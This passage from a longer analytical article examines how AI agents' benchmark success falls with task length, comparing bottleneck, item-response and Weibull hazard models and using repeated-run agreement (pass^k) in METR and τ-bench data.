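| 1,000 | 99.93% | 3.2 |

The second column holds for any distribution of difficulty, but the third depends on how common extremely hard requirements are. If they were more common than in a normal distribution, each tenfold increase in length would require a larger gain in ability.

On any single task, success jumps from never to always when ability passes the hardest requirement. Across many random tasks, these jumps happen at different levels of ability, so the average success rate rises as gradually as in the product model. Raising it from 10% to 90% takes the same 22-fold cut, but in the share of requirements that are too hard to meet.

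The derivation assumes that the difficulties of a task's requirements are drawn independently, but in a real task they are probably similar. If all of a task's requirements were equally hard, average success would be F(a) at any length. If they were only similar in difficulty, average success would fall with length, but more slowly than F(a)ⁿ.

### One bottleneck shared by every task

The hardest requirement can be the same from task to task. Suppose an agent debugging the oxDNA input files identifies the faulty setting only 10% of the time, but gets each of the other four steps right 99% of the time. Its success rate is 0.10 × 0.99⁴, or 9.6%. Doubling the number of easy steps lowers this only to 9.2%, and making them all perfect raises it only to 10%. If the agent instead learns to identify the faulty setting 90% of the time, it succeeds 86% of the time.

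In general, with one hard step of accuracy b and n − 1 easy steps of accuracy q,

$$P(\text{success}) = b\,q^{\,n-1}$$

As long as q is close to 1 and n is not too large, task success depends mostly on b. A plot of task success against training compute then has the same shape as a plot for the hard step alone. Any flat start or steep climb in that plot comes from how the model learns the hard step, not from the number of steps.

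If all the tasks in a benchmark share a bottleneck, scores could jump on every task at once. Tool use may have been such a bottleneck for early agents, which needed tools even to submit an answer on METR's longer tasks. Kwa and colleagues describe a run in which GPT-3 did not write a tool call in the right format even after a reminder. GPT-3 completed 65% of METR's single-step tasks, which don't require tools, and none of the HCAST tasks. GPT-3.5 scored 95% on the single-step tasks and 1% on HCAST, and the first GPT-4 scored 98% and 23%.

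The product model can explain the later scores too. A chain of 90 steps at 95% accuracy succeeds 1% of the time, and a chain of 73 steps at 98% succeeds 23% of the time. These step counts are plausible for tasks that take people up to 30 hours, so the scores alone don't show that tool use was the bottleneck. GPT-3's malformed tool calls are better evidence because they show which step went wrong.

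Once a model gets past one bottleneck, another may take its place. Kwa and colleagues sorted a sample of failed runs by cause. A November 2023 version of GPT-4 repeated an action that wasn't working in 12 of 31 failures, while OpenAI's later o1 did so in 2 of 32. Giving up too early accounted for 8 of GPT-4's failures and 16 of o1's. Kwa and colleagues caution that o1's failures came from harder tasks, which may partly explain the change in causes.

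### Ability minus difficulty

A strict threshold allows no chance at all, but agents sometimes pass and fail the same task. Item-response models, which psychologists developed to analyse exams, replace the threshold with a slope. Each test-taker has an ability a and each question has a difficulty d, and the chance of a right answer is

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(a-d)\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function from METR's formula. With β = 1, an agent whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. It succeeds 73% of the time when its ability is one unit higher, 95% when it is three units higher and 5% when it is three units lower. A larger β makes the change steeper, and as β grows without limit the model turns back into the strict threshold.

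METR's curve is an item-response model with log T50 as the agent's ability and log t, the logarithm of human time, as the task's difficulty. Kwa and colleagues describe two ways it differs from the standard method. Exam designers usually estimate a question's difficulty from the test-takers' answers, while METR fixes it in advance from human times. METR also gives each agent its own slope, where the standard model gives one to each question. These choices let METR calculate an agent's time horizon without using other agents' results, and express it in minutes instead of an abstract score. The drawback is that the curve treats all tasks of the same length as equally difficult.

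Barry compared METR's curve with several alternatives by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting each agent's results on it. A logistic curve with the same slope for all agents predicted best, though curves with quite different shapes did almost as well. In the same-slope version, agents differ only in ability, as they do in the simple threshold model. Holmes and Schmitt, who fitted METR's curve to their Project Euler results, call it a convenient form that does not describe how a model's reasoning breaks down.

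### Difficulty beyond length

If single requirements decide success, some tasks should be much harder for agents than others of the same length. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Jonas Moss estimated how much harder. In his model, each task has its own slope and difficulty. Average difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, but a task's difficulty can lie above or below that line. Moss fitted this model, together with a trend in ability over time, to METR's enlarged suite.

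Moss found that difficulty varied widely among tasks of the same length, and a sizable share of tasks were as hard for models as an average task 22 times as long. This spread has no effect on T50 but lowers success rates that would otherwise be above one half. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty, and the slope is 1. If half the tasks of that length are three units easier than average and half are three units harder, the agent succeeds on 99% of the easier tasks and 17% of the harder ones, for an average of 58%. In Moss's model, the spread cut Claude 3.7 Sonnet's T80 from 21 minutes for a task of average difficulty to under one minute for a random task.

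Kwa and Barry replied in the comments. Moss had written that METR's method describes a task of average difficulty, but METR fits its curve to the results on every task at each length, so the curve already partly reflects the spread in difficulty. Moss withdrew the claim. Barry had built a similar model, and its T80 estimates for recent agents were about twice METR's rather than far below them. He suspected that Moss had counted errors in the human times as differences in difficulty.

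Those errors are large. In his note for METR, Barry calculates that 80% of researchers' estimates of task length are within a factor of four of the true value. If researchers rate a four-hour task as a one-hour task, it will look unusually hard for its length, although its true length may fully explain the difficulty. Moss treated the recorded times as exact, so his results show that recorded length is an imperfect guide to difficulty, but not how much of the remaining spread comes from the tasks themselves.

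Drew Nguyen and Fithian dropped another assumption, that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They fitted two models to the results of 26 AI systems on the same 228 tasks. The first lets difficulty follow any smooth curve that never falls as tasks get longer. The second also gives each of the 79 task families, and each task within a family, its own deviation from the curve. They tested both models on families left out of the fit, using 12 measures of predictive accuracy. Both did better than a logistic curve with a shared slope on all 12, although for most individual systems the difference could have been due to chance.

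The curve they found is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Raising T50 from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The flat stretch is hard to reconcile with a constant hazard, under which an agent that succeeds on 90% of two-minute tasks would succeed on only 21% of 30-minute tasks.

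A bottleneck model can explain the flat stretch if tasks of 2 to 30 minutes have similar hardest requirements and the longer ones mainly add easy steps. But here too, the human times may be the cause. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent 25% to 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. So two tasks could differ in length mostly because of their instructions.

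Nguyen and Fithian also rescaled their ability scores to minutes and compared them with METR's time horizons. The rescaled scores matched METR's horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), more closely than the horizons from their own second model did. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that METR's chart may in effect show a general ability score, whatever the exact relation between the time a task takes humans and its difficulty.

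### What a difficulty score leaves open

All these results are also consistent with failure coming from many small risks. In the product model, too, tasks of equal length differ in difficulty if they have different numbers of steps or step error rates. An item-response model can show that one task is harder than another, but not whether the agent fails it at one particular point or at any of a hundred.

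For example, an agent may succeed on a task 60% of the time because it meets one hard requirement 60% of the time, or because the task has 51 steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time. The task has the same difficulty score in both cases, but help would have different effects. If a person did the hardest step for the agent, its success rate would rise to nearly 100% in the first case but only to 60.5% in the second.

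Two findings count against a pure bottleneck model. Under that model, an agent that meets every requirement up to a high level should never fail a trivial task, but Barry reports that models occasionally do. When he changed every failure of Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, its estimated T50 fell from 12 hours to 9, because the logistic curve fitted without those failures was steeper. The running-total test by Sinha and colleagues is a clearer counterexample, because most runs went wrong within 15 turns even though the models could do each part of the task almost perfectly.

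The bottleneck model could fit this result if keeping a total over 15 turns counts as a harder requirement than keeping it over two. But that makes the model difficult to distinguish from one in which the risk of an error rises with length. To tell them apart, researchers would need to measure a requirement's difficulty separately from the length of the task that contains it.

Success rates by task length cannot distinguish a single bottleneck from risk spread over many steps. Zhao shows that agents whose risk changes within a task in very different ways can produce the same time-horizon curve. To tell them apart, Zhao proposes running the same task repeatedly at several lengths, with each shorter version stopping partway through the full one. If success falls a little with each added stretch, many steps carry some risk. If it falls sharply at one stretch and hardly at all elsewhere, the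 bottleneck is in that stretch.

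## Whether failures are random or recur on the same tasks

Repeated runs of the same task can distinguish an agent that lacks certain abilities from one that slips at random, even if their average success rates are equal. A missing ability makes the agent fail every run of a task that requires it, while random slips affect only some runs. Suppose Agent A always passes the same half of the tasks and always fails the rest, while Agent B has an even chance of passing any task on each run. Retrying a failed task would never help Agent A, but Agent B would pass half the time.

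### Measuring agreement between runs

The usual measure is *pass^k*, the probability that k separate runs of the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for customer-service agents, which have to handle the same request correctly every time. An older measure, *pass@k*, is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. It suits programming problems, where automatic tests can pick out a working solution.

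If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, the estimates for that task are

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}, \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Eight runs of a task form 28 pairs. If six of the runs succeed, 15 pairs contain two successes and only one contains two failures, so pass^2 is 54% and pass@2 is 96%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that both formulas assume earlier attempts change nothing for later ones, so testers have to reset files and databases between runs.

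If every task had the same chance of success p, and runs were independent, pass^k would be p to the power k. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) proves that pass^k is higher than this whenever the chance of success varies with something the runs share, such as the task's difficulty or the prompt's wording. Pass^k can be at most p, which happens when the agent always passes some tasks and always fails the rest. Agent A's pass^2 is therefore 50% and Agent B's is 25%.

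With two runs, the excess over p² is exactly the variance of the success chance across tasks. The same two numbers also give the chance that a retry works:

$$P(\text{retry succeeds} \mid \text{first run failed}) = \frac{p - \text{pass}^2}{1-p}$$

Tran-Truong and Le suggest using the gap between pass^k and the k-th power of the single-run success rate as a quick check for hidden differences between runs, but they tested this only on simulated runs. Almost any real benchmark will show some gap because some tasks are harder than others, so the size of the gap is more informative than its existence. The check also doesn't identify the cause of the gap.

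### Unequal risk between steps, tasks and runs

Average step accuracy is a poor predictor of task success when the risk of error differs between tasks. The next table gives calculated results for 20-step tasks, with an average step accuracy of 95% in every row.

| How the risk is spread | One run succeeds | Two runs both succeed | A retry after a failure succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step at 95% | 36% | 13% | 36% |
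| 19 steps at 99%, one at 19% | 16% | 2% | 16% |
| Half the tasks at 100% per step, half at 90% | 56% | 51% | 12% |
| Half the runs of every task at 100% per step, half at 90% | 56% | 31% | 56% |

For a given average step accuracy, variation between the steps of one task lowers its success rate, while variation between tasks or runs raises the average success rate. A task's success rate is the product of its step accuracies, and a product of numbers with a fixed average is largest when they are all equal. Success rates across tasks or runs are averaged after this multiplication. Raising step accuracy from 95% to 100% increases success on a 20-step task by 64 percentage points, while lowering it to 90% reduces success by only 24. Average success is therefore higher when half the tasks or runs have 100% step accuracy and half have 90% than when all have 95%.

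The last two rows of the table have the same success rate, but a failure should be handled differently in each. When the risk differs between tasks, nearly all failures come from the risky tasks, and a retry is as likely to fail as the first attempt. Retrying helps more when the risk differs between runs, because the new run's risk doesn't depend on the failed run's.

The row with one hard step assumes the agent has a 19% chance of completing that step on every attempt. If the agent instead always completed the step on 19% of tasks and never on the rest, the success rate would still be 16%, but a retry after a failure would succeed only 3% of the time.

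### One cause behind many failures

An early mistake can make later errors unavoidable, so that errors cluster in the same runs. Yao and colleagues describe a customer who wants to exchange two items from an order. The shop allows only one exchange per order, so the agent has to collect both items before it calls the exchange tool. OpenAI's GPT-4o exchanged one item straight away, which made it impossible to exchange the other, so the run was bound to fail however reliably the agent handled the remaining steps.

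Whether a misreading recurs on the same task depends on its cause. Suppose an agent misreads its instructions 5% of the time and otherwise gets everything right. If the misreading is random and equally likely in every run, the agent passes a single run 95% of the time and eight runs in a row 66% of the time. If instead 5% of tasks have instructions that the agent always misreads, it passes eight runs in a row on 95% of tasks, and retrying the other tasks doesn't help.

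Yao and colleagues also removed the rules from the agents' instructions. On airline tasks, where the rules are complicated, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 33% to 11%, while the weaker GPT-3.5's fell only from 11% to 10%. GPT-3.5 apparently made little use of the rules when it had them. It would then fail tasks that depend on those rules repeatedly, since sampling another answer doesn't give it the ability to apply them.

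*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) gives a contrasting case from Toolathlon, a benchmark of tasks that need many tools. Two runs of the same model on the same task began with the same four actions. One finished correctly after two more, while the other left the usual path at the sixth action and made 32 further tool calls without writing the required file. The agent could do the task, so restarting the failed run was worth trying.

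Runs can also fail together for a reason unrelated to the task, such as a faulty server that affects every run launched the same afternoon. Zhao checked METR's data for this by comparing pairs of runs that started close together with pairs that started further apart. In the enlarged suite, the estimated extra correlation between runs in the same batch was −0.04, with a confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.09. This rules out a large average effect but not a modest one. In simulations, the test detected a true extra correlation of 0.1 at most 13% of the time.

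### Customer-service agents

In τ-bench, an agent talks to a customer played by a language model, follows a company's written rules and changes records in a database. Software checks whether the database ended in the one correct state and whether the agent gave the customer the necessary information. The customer's wording varies between runs of the same task.

GPT-4o, the best model that Yao and colleagues tested, succeeded in 61% of single runs on the 115 retail tasks, but its pass^8, the chance of passing the same task in all eight runs, was slightly below 25%. They took this as a sign of how inconsistent agents are, and from a shop's point of view they are inconsistent. If GPT-4o had been equally likely to fail every task, its pass^8 would have been only 2%. If it had always passed some tasks and always failed the rest, the figure would have been 61%. GPT-4o was therefore somewhere between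 Agent A and Agent B.

*SEATauBench* (2026), a later adaptation to South-East Asian languages, divides pass^k by the single-run success rate. For GPT-4o's original scores, this ratio is about 0.4 at k = 8, so after one success, the next seven runs would all succeed about 40% of the time.

These two scores also limit how well retries could have worked. Taking pass^8 as 25%, the chance that retrying a failed task would succeed was between 19% and 48%, compared with 61% for a first attempt. It would be 19% if GPT-4o always failed 30% of the tasks and had an 88% chance of passing each of the others. It would be 48% if GPT-4o always passed 25% of the tasks and had a 48% chance of passing each of the others.

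GPT-4o's results date from 2024. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released up to mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They ran each model five times on each task, using tasks from τ-bench's airline section and from GAIA, a benchmark of research questions that require web browsing and file handling. Consistency remained low for all the models, and the newest ones did not reliably improve on both benchmarks.

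Rabanser and colleagues score consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 if all runs succeed or all fail, and 0 if they split evenly. This is a strict measure, since four successes in five runs score only 0.36. They found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggested that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a problem. Part of the reason may be that smaller models fail more tasks in every run.

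### Agreement in METR's data

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) points out that a 50% time horizon cannot distinguish an agent with a consistent strategy from an erratic one. But METR also publishes the result of each run, and Nguyen and Fithian used these results to check how often all of an AI system's runs on a task had the same outcome. This happened for 83% of system-task pairs. If runs were independent and success depended only on the system and on how long the task takes humans, the figure would be about 60%.

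The expected agreement rate of 60% is already high because METR's tasks range from seconds to 30 hours, and many are far too easy or far too hard for a given system. But only 17% of the pairings had mixed results, compared with the expected 40%. Six independent runs of a task with a 50% chance of success would all have the same result only 3% of the time. For them to agree 83% of the time, the chance of success would have to be about 97% or 3%.

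Runs on the same task can agree more often without one run affecting another, because tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian's fuller model gives each task its own difficulty but still includes a correlation between runs, because one ability score and one difficulty score don't fully describe how well a given system does on a given task. On one of METR's own software issues, described earlier, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded in all five runs and GPT-4o in none.

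Repeated runs of the same task can often agree even if the product model holds within each task. Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, and two tasks that take humans equally long have 10 and 300 steps. The agent succeeds on about 90% of runs of the 10-step task and 5% of runs of the 300-step task, so most sets of repeated runs will be nearly unanimous. Retrying the 300-step task fails almost as often as it would if the agent lacked a necessary skill, even though the agent can do every step.

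The agreement figure limits how much a retry can help across METR's suite. With six runs per pairing, even if every mixed case split evenly, a first run would fail and a second succeed only about 5% of the time. This average includes the many tasks that a system always passes or cannot pass. Retries should help most on tasks near the system's time horizon, where mixed results are more likely.

*The reliability gap*, a 2026 preprint by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, looks at how agreement between runs affects the time horizon. According to Zhao, Merlet Echavarría used the same METR data to fit curves for the probability that four runs all succeed. The task length at which this probability is 50% was on average 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary T50 in the enlarged suite and 2.3 times shorter in the original. An agent with a T50 of two hours would thus pass all four runs half the time on tasks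 of about 50 minutes.

If each task always passed or always failed, requiring four successes would not shorten the horizon at all. If all tasks of a given length carried the same risk, METR's curve would imply a horizon at least five times shorter for an agent whose T80 is a quarter of its T50 or less. The measured reduction is again in between. For an agent whose T80 is exactly a quarter of its T50, and if the four-run curve is as steep as the ordinary one, all four runs would succeed about 30% of the time on tasks as long as T50. A retry after a failure on such tasks would then succeed between 16% and 29% of the time, although half of all first attempts do. (Zhao also uses agreement between runs to infer whether the hazard rises or falls during a task, but that takes further assumptions.)

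### What retries achieved

*Patch-to-PoC* (2026) measured the effect of retries directly. An agent had to reproduce 100 known security flaws in the Linux kernel, working from the patches that fixed them. It reproduced 56 in one run and 52 in another, with 45 in common. If the runs had been independent and the agent equally likely to succeed on every flaw, about 29 would have been in common.

| | If every task carried the same risk | Observed |
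|---|---|---|
| Solved in both runs | 29 | 45 |
| Solved in exactly one run | 50 | 18 |
| Solved in neither run | 21 | 37 |

The agent reproduced 56 flaws in the first run and failed to reproduce 44. In a second run, it reproduced seven of those 44 (16%), and in a third, it reproduced one of the remaining 37. Further runs added none, so the total stayed at 64.

However, a few failed runs don't prove that an agent can't do a task. An agent with a 30% chance of success on each run fails three runs in a row about a third of the time. *Capable but Unreliable* counts the tasks that a model solved in some but not all of three runs, and treats that number as the most tasks that better reliability could recover. That limit is too low, because the model probably failed some tasks all three times by chance.

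A model's settings also affect whether failures recur. When a language model is set to choose the most likely next token every time instead of drawing one at random, its runs become nearly identical, and a slip can recur as if it were a missing ability. Rabanser and colleagues used this setting wherever a model allowed it and still found inconsistent results, which they attribute to causes such as rounding differences and varying server load.

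An agent may also fail the same task repeatedly because the task itself is flawed. Even a perfect agent would fail every run of a task with a wrong answer key. Rabanser and colleagues excluded 24 of τ-bench's 50 original airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Success rates were considerably higher on the remaining 26 tasks, but consistency did not improve for all agents.

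When failures recur, the next attempt has to differ from the last. Many of the models that Rabanser and colleagues tested were sensitive to harmless rewording of their instructions, so a clearer prompt may be enough. A different model may also succeed, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did where GPT-4o failed. In customer service, a second attempt may be impossible. After GPT-4o exchanged one item, the shop's rules barred another exchange on that order, so even an agent that understood its mistake could not have corrected it.

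## Whether the risk of failure falls, holds or rises during a task

Ord's half-life model assumes that an agent's risk of failure stays the same throughout a task. Early in 2026, a new fit to METR's data persuaded him that the risk falls. In November, a reanalysis showed that the fit can't support this conclusion and found some heavily qualified evidence that the risk rises.

### The Weibull fits

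A Weibull curve allows the hazard to change as a task goes on:

$$P(\text{success}) = e^{-(t/s)^k}$$

Here s sets the length of task the agent can manage and k sets the shape of the curve. Each time t doubles, the hazard is multiplied by 2^(k−1). With k = 1 the hazard stays constant, and the curve is Ord's exponential. With k = 0.6 it falls by about a quarter at each doubling, and with k = 2 it doubles.

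In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted this curve to METR's results. Ord reports that k was below 1 for every model, by more than chance would explain. According to Zhao, Hamilton estimated k at 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. Newer models could do longer tasks because their hazard was lower throughout, while k hardly changed.

The next table shows what these shapes mean for success rates. All three columns are calculated for a T50 of one hour.

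| Human task time | k = 1 (constant hazard) | k = 0.6 (many agents) | k = 0.37 (humans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

A low k therefore lowers success rates on short tasks and raises them on long ones. Unlike a constant hazard, it also fits the slow fall in people's success rates on long tasks and the gap between T80 and T50 for METR's agents. Their T80 is four to six times shorter than their T50, and a k between 0.6 and 0.8 would make it about four to seven times shorter.

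In February, Ord noted that a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits better, so the fit alone would not have persuaded him. He was persuaded because k came out below 1 for every model. However, the models attempted the same tasks, and any peculiarity of those tasks would push every estimate in the same direction, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. Ord was also puzzled by Claude Opus 4.5, which had an excellent T50 but an average T80. An unusually low k would explain the difference, but its k was similar to that of other agents. He suspected that there was too little data on any one model.

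Ord reports that METR's log-logistic curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull curve in Hamilton's comparison, and in Barry's note for METR the two predicted left-out tasks about equally well. Using METR's curve would still not give a constant hazard. Its hazard also falls when T80 is a quarter of T50 or less.

### How constant risks produce a falling average

A mix of riskier and safer tasks, like the earlier example with half-lives of 20 minutes and three hours, can also produce the values of k that Hamilton found. If an agent has a constant hazard of 0.1 per hour on half of all tasks and 1.0 per hour on the other half, the average hazard among surviving runs falls from 0.55 towards 0.1 per hour. A Weibull curve fitted to the success rates at half an hour (78%) and eight hours (22%) then has k = 0.64, well within Hamilton's range for leading models. Zhao got a lower value, 0.53, by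 fitting a Weibull curve to simulated tasks that each had a constant hazard but differed widely in difficulty.

Ord's 2026 post doesn't discuss this effect, although he raised it in 2025. Demographers have long known about it in populations, where the frailest members die first and leave a hardier group behind.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* draws the same distinction between the average hazard of all surviving runs and the hazard of a particular run, which can depend on the task and what has happened so far. It also warns that mixing tasks can make failures look easier to predict than they are. In one pooled data set, almost every comparison used to score a failure predictor was between runs of different tasks. Among runs of the same task, the predictor's early guesses about which would fail were close to chance.

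Pooling tasks can even reverse the relationship between run length and failure. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) examines 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. Across tasks, longer runs were more likely to fail, because harder tasks make agents take more steps. On the same task, however, the agents that succeeded took more steps than those that failed.

### Why the human curve is flatter

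Ord concludes from the fits that an important gap remains between how people's and agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer. But his earlier caution about mixing people of different ability also applies to k, because the human curve averages over people as well as tasks, while an agent's curve averages only over tasks.

The way METR collected human times also affects the estimate. If people gave up on short tasks as readily as on long ones, that would flatten the curve. But according to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, METR in effect stopped most attempts at eight hours, which makes the curve steeper by turning slow attempts at long tasks into failures. The true human k could therefore be above or below 0.37. Having people repeat the tasks can't settle this, because they would remember their first attempts.

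### The curve gives only a lower bound

Zhao derives what can be inferred about the hazard within tasks from a success curve. In this model, every task has the same shape k but its own difficulty factor z, which multiplies the hazard throughout the task. Averaging over tasks with different z can make the hazard seem to fall faster or rise more slowly than it does, but never the reverse. The k of the averaged curve is therefore a lower bound on the k within tasks.

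An averaged k of 0.6 is compatible with a within-task k of 0.6, 1, 2 or more. Hamilton's fits rule out a within-task hazard that falls more steeply than the averaged one, but they don't show that the within-task hazard falls at all. More data of the same kind would not help, because even a perfectly measured averaged curve would be compatible with all these values.

For METR's log-logistic curve, a T80 below a quarter of T50 is compatible with a falling, constant or rising hazard. If T80 is more than a quarter of T50, only a rising hazard fits.

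Others had made the general point informally. According to Zhao, Pranay Mahendrakar argued in the preprint *Three hazards under one horizon* (October 2026) that the constant-hazard, step-by-step and log-logistic models describe different levels of the same data. Mahendrakar recommended that evaluators run each task repeatedly and report the distribution of success rates across tasks.

### What a second run adds

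Zhao's main contribution is a way to estimate k from such repeated runs. The chance that one run of a task succeeds is e^(−z(t/s)^k). If runs are independent, the chance that two both succeed is the square of this:

$$\left(e^{-z(t/s)^k}\right)^2 = e^{-2z(t/s)^k} = e^{-z\left(2^{1/k}\,t/s\right)^k}$$

The chance of succeeding twice at length t therefore equals the chance of succeeding once at length 2^(1/k) × t. This holds for any z, so it also holds for the average over all tasks, however much they differ. With task length on a log2 scale, the curve for two successes is the single-run curve moved left by 1/k doublings.

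With a constant hazard, two one-hour runs carry the same risk as one two-hour run, so the shift is exactly one doubling. If the hazard rises during a run, the second hour is riskier than the first, so two one-hour runs are safer than one two-hour run and the shift is less than one doubling. If the hazard falls, the shift is more than one doubling.

The next table applies this to three cases that Zhao plots. All three have the same single-run curve, here with a T50 of 60 minutes.

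| Hazard within each task | k | One run succeeds at 60 minutes | Two runs both succeed at 60 minutes | Task length at which two runs both succeed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | 0.8 | 50% | 33% | 25 minutes |
| Constant | 1 | 50% | 36% | 30 minutes |
| Rises | 2 | 50% | 43% | 42 minutes |

The differences are small, so the method needs many tasks, but the hazard doesn't have to follow a Weibull curve exactly. If the average hazard up to any point in a task never increases with length, the shift is at least one, whatever the hazard's shape.

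Under the same formula, T50 for four runs is shorter by a factor of 4^(1/k). Merlet Echavarría found a reduction of 2.3 to 2.4 times in METR's data, which would imply a k of about 1.6 and therefore a rising hazard.

### METR's runs reanalysed

Zhao applied the method to the original suite (TH1.0) and the enlarged one (TH1.1), estimating 1/k with a 95% confidence interval for each model. No interval lay entirely above one in either release, whichever tasks or pairs of runs the main analyses included. These data therefore contain no evidence that the hazard falls within tasks, though Zhao does not treat this as evidence against a fall.

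The evidence for a rising hazard comes from the leading models, which Zhao defines as those with a T50 of at least 100 minutes. For each analysis, the table shows how many of the leading models with enough data had an interval entirely below one.

| Data used | TH1.0 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks that people completed under timing | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
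| Only tasks with estimated human times | – | 0 of 6 |

In TH1.0, the estimates for all five leading models stayed below one even when Zhao used only pairs of runs from different batches, which removes the effect of problems shared by runs launched together. The estimates ranged from 0.24 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (k of about 4) to 0.43 for Claude Opus 4.5 (k of about 2.3).

The result for TH1.1 depends on how METR obtained the human times. Across the models Zhao could analyse, the median of 1/k was 0.66 with every task included, 0.78 with only the tasks that had measured times and 0.98 with only those that had estimated times. The combined figure is lower than either part, which suggests that some of the apparent rise comes from mixing two kinds of tasks. However, the medians cover somewhat different sets of models, and Zhao has not identified the cause. Dropping the tasks with estimated times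 also leaves less data on the longest tasks, where leading models fail most, because METR has few measured times for them.

TH1.1 is not an independent check on TH1.0 either, because 155 tasks appear in both.

The size of the estimates is also a reason for caution. If k were 4, an agent that completes a task 90% of the time would complete one twice as long only 19% of the time, compared with 81% under a constant hazard. It seems unlikely that ordinary work gets riskier so quickly. A simpler explanation is that agents lack some of the abilities the tasks require. An agent that always passes some tasks and always fails the rest has a 1/k of zero in Zhao's model, which is the steepest possible rise in risk, even if its risk stays constant during every task.

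### What the result depends on

The method treats any agreement between runs, beyond what chance would produce, as a sign that tasks differ in difficulty. If runs agree for other reasons, such as a server fault that affects them all, the estimate of 1/k is too low and the hazard appears to rise. In TH1.1, the remaining correlation between runs would have to be at least 0.26 to bring a leading model's estimate up to one, and the correlation Zhao measured within batches was well below that. For the leading models in TH1.0, the measurement was too imprecise to rule out a correlation large enough to do this, so Zhao relies on pairs of runs from different batches. Those pairs would still be misleading if a problem affected several batches.

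Zhao also assumes that the spread in difficulty is the same at every length. This is doubtful for METR's suite, because its shortest tasks are single questions and some of its longest are machine-learning research. In Zhao's worked examples, where the true value was 0.5, a mix of tasks that changed with length produced an estimate of 0.70 in one case and 0.32 in another. Nguyen and Fithian's fuller model lets the spread vary with human time, but they did not study how the hazard changes within a task.

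Errors in human times are less of a threat to the finding, because random errors would make 1/k look larger than it is and so hide a rising hazard. When Zhao corrected for the amount of error that Barry had estimated, the median 1/k for leading models fell from 0.52 to 0.43 in TH1.1 and from 0.39 to 0.34 in TH1.0. But the correction is too large if the true times are scattered around METR's figures, rather than METR's figures around the true times.

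The most important assumption is that a long task behaves like a short one continued. Without it, k describes only how difficulty varies from one task to another, not what happens during a run. A k above 1 would then mean only that difficulty for agents grows faster than the time humans need. METR's data can't be used to test this assumption, because each task has only one length.

Results in *Beyond pass@1* suggest that the assumption can be wrong. Its agents were more likely to fail before finishing the first subtask when the whole task was longer. For GLM-4.5 Air, the share of these early failures rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones, and for DeepSeek V3 from 2% to 11%. If long tasks were short ones with more work added at the end, the risk at the start would be the same. The paper takes the increase as a sign that errors at different steps are correlated, but it would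 also appear if longer tasks had harder beginnings.

Zhao's paper is a recent single-author preprint. Zhao discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation, wrote the code and drafted the text, but reports having personally checked the proofs and results. The formula for two runs takes only a line of algebra, so any reader can verify it. The reanalysis involves many more choices, so its results deserve less confidence until someone else reproduces them, even though the code is public.

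### Hazards observed within runs

Some experiments record when each run fails, so the hazard doesn't have to be inferred from tasks of different lengths. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026), models played characters who could either wait or eat at each of about 20 simulated minutes. GPT-4o-mini's hazard was low and nearly flat, apart from occasional late spikes. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B mostly gave in during the first two or three minutes. Llama 3.1 8B's hazard peaked early and rose again after minute 14. These results show that the hazard can differ in shape between models and can fall and then rise within a task, though resisting temptation in a role-play is very different from debugging.

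*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* found that a constant risk per step usually best described how success varied with task length. Within long runs, however, average step accuracy fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last, which the paper calls a rising hazard. A hazard is the risk of failure among runs that have not yet failed, but this average appears to include steps taken after an agent's first error, which tended to come about a third of the way through. A drop in accuracy after the first error would produce the same figures even if the risk of making that error did not rise.

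### The same task at several lengths

Measuring the same task at several lengths would show more about how the risk of failure changes during a task than any new fit to METR's curve. Some benchmarks already come close to this. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) builds families of tasks that need progressively more steps, but a longer task in a family isn't necessarily an extension of a shorter one.

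In their chains of software tickets, Wan and colleagues kept the simulated companies, tools and difficulty labels the same at every length. The pass rate was 92.9% on single tickets and 74.4% on chains of 20. Taken at face value, these rates imply that the risk of failure falls steeply, from 7% for a single ticket to an average of 1.5% per ticket in a chain of 20. But the longer chains contained fewer steps than tickets, and the pass rate did not fall steadily as chains got longer. If each chain had continued the shorter ones, a longer chain could have scored higher only by chance.

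Zhao proposes stopping one task at several points, which would show directly whether the risk of failure falls, holds or rises. The table shows the calculated success rates for an agent that gets through the first hour 80% of the time.

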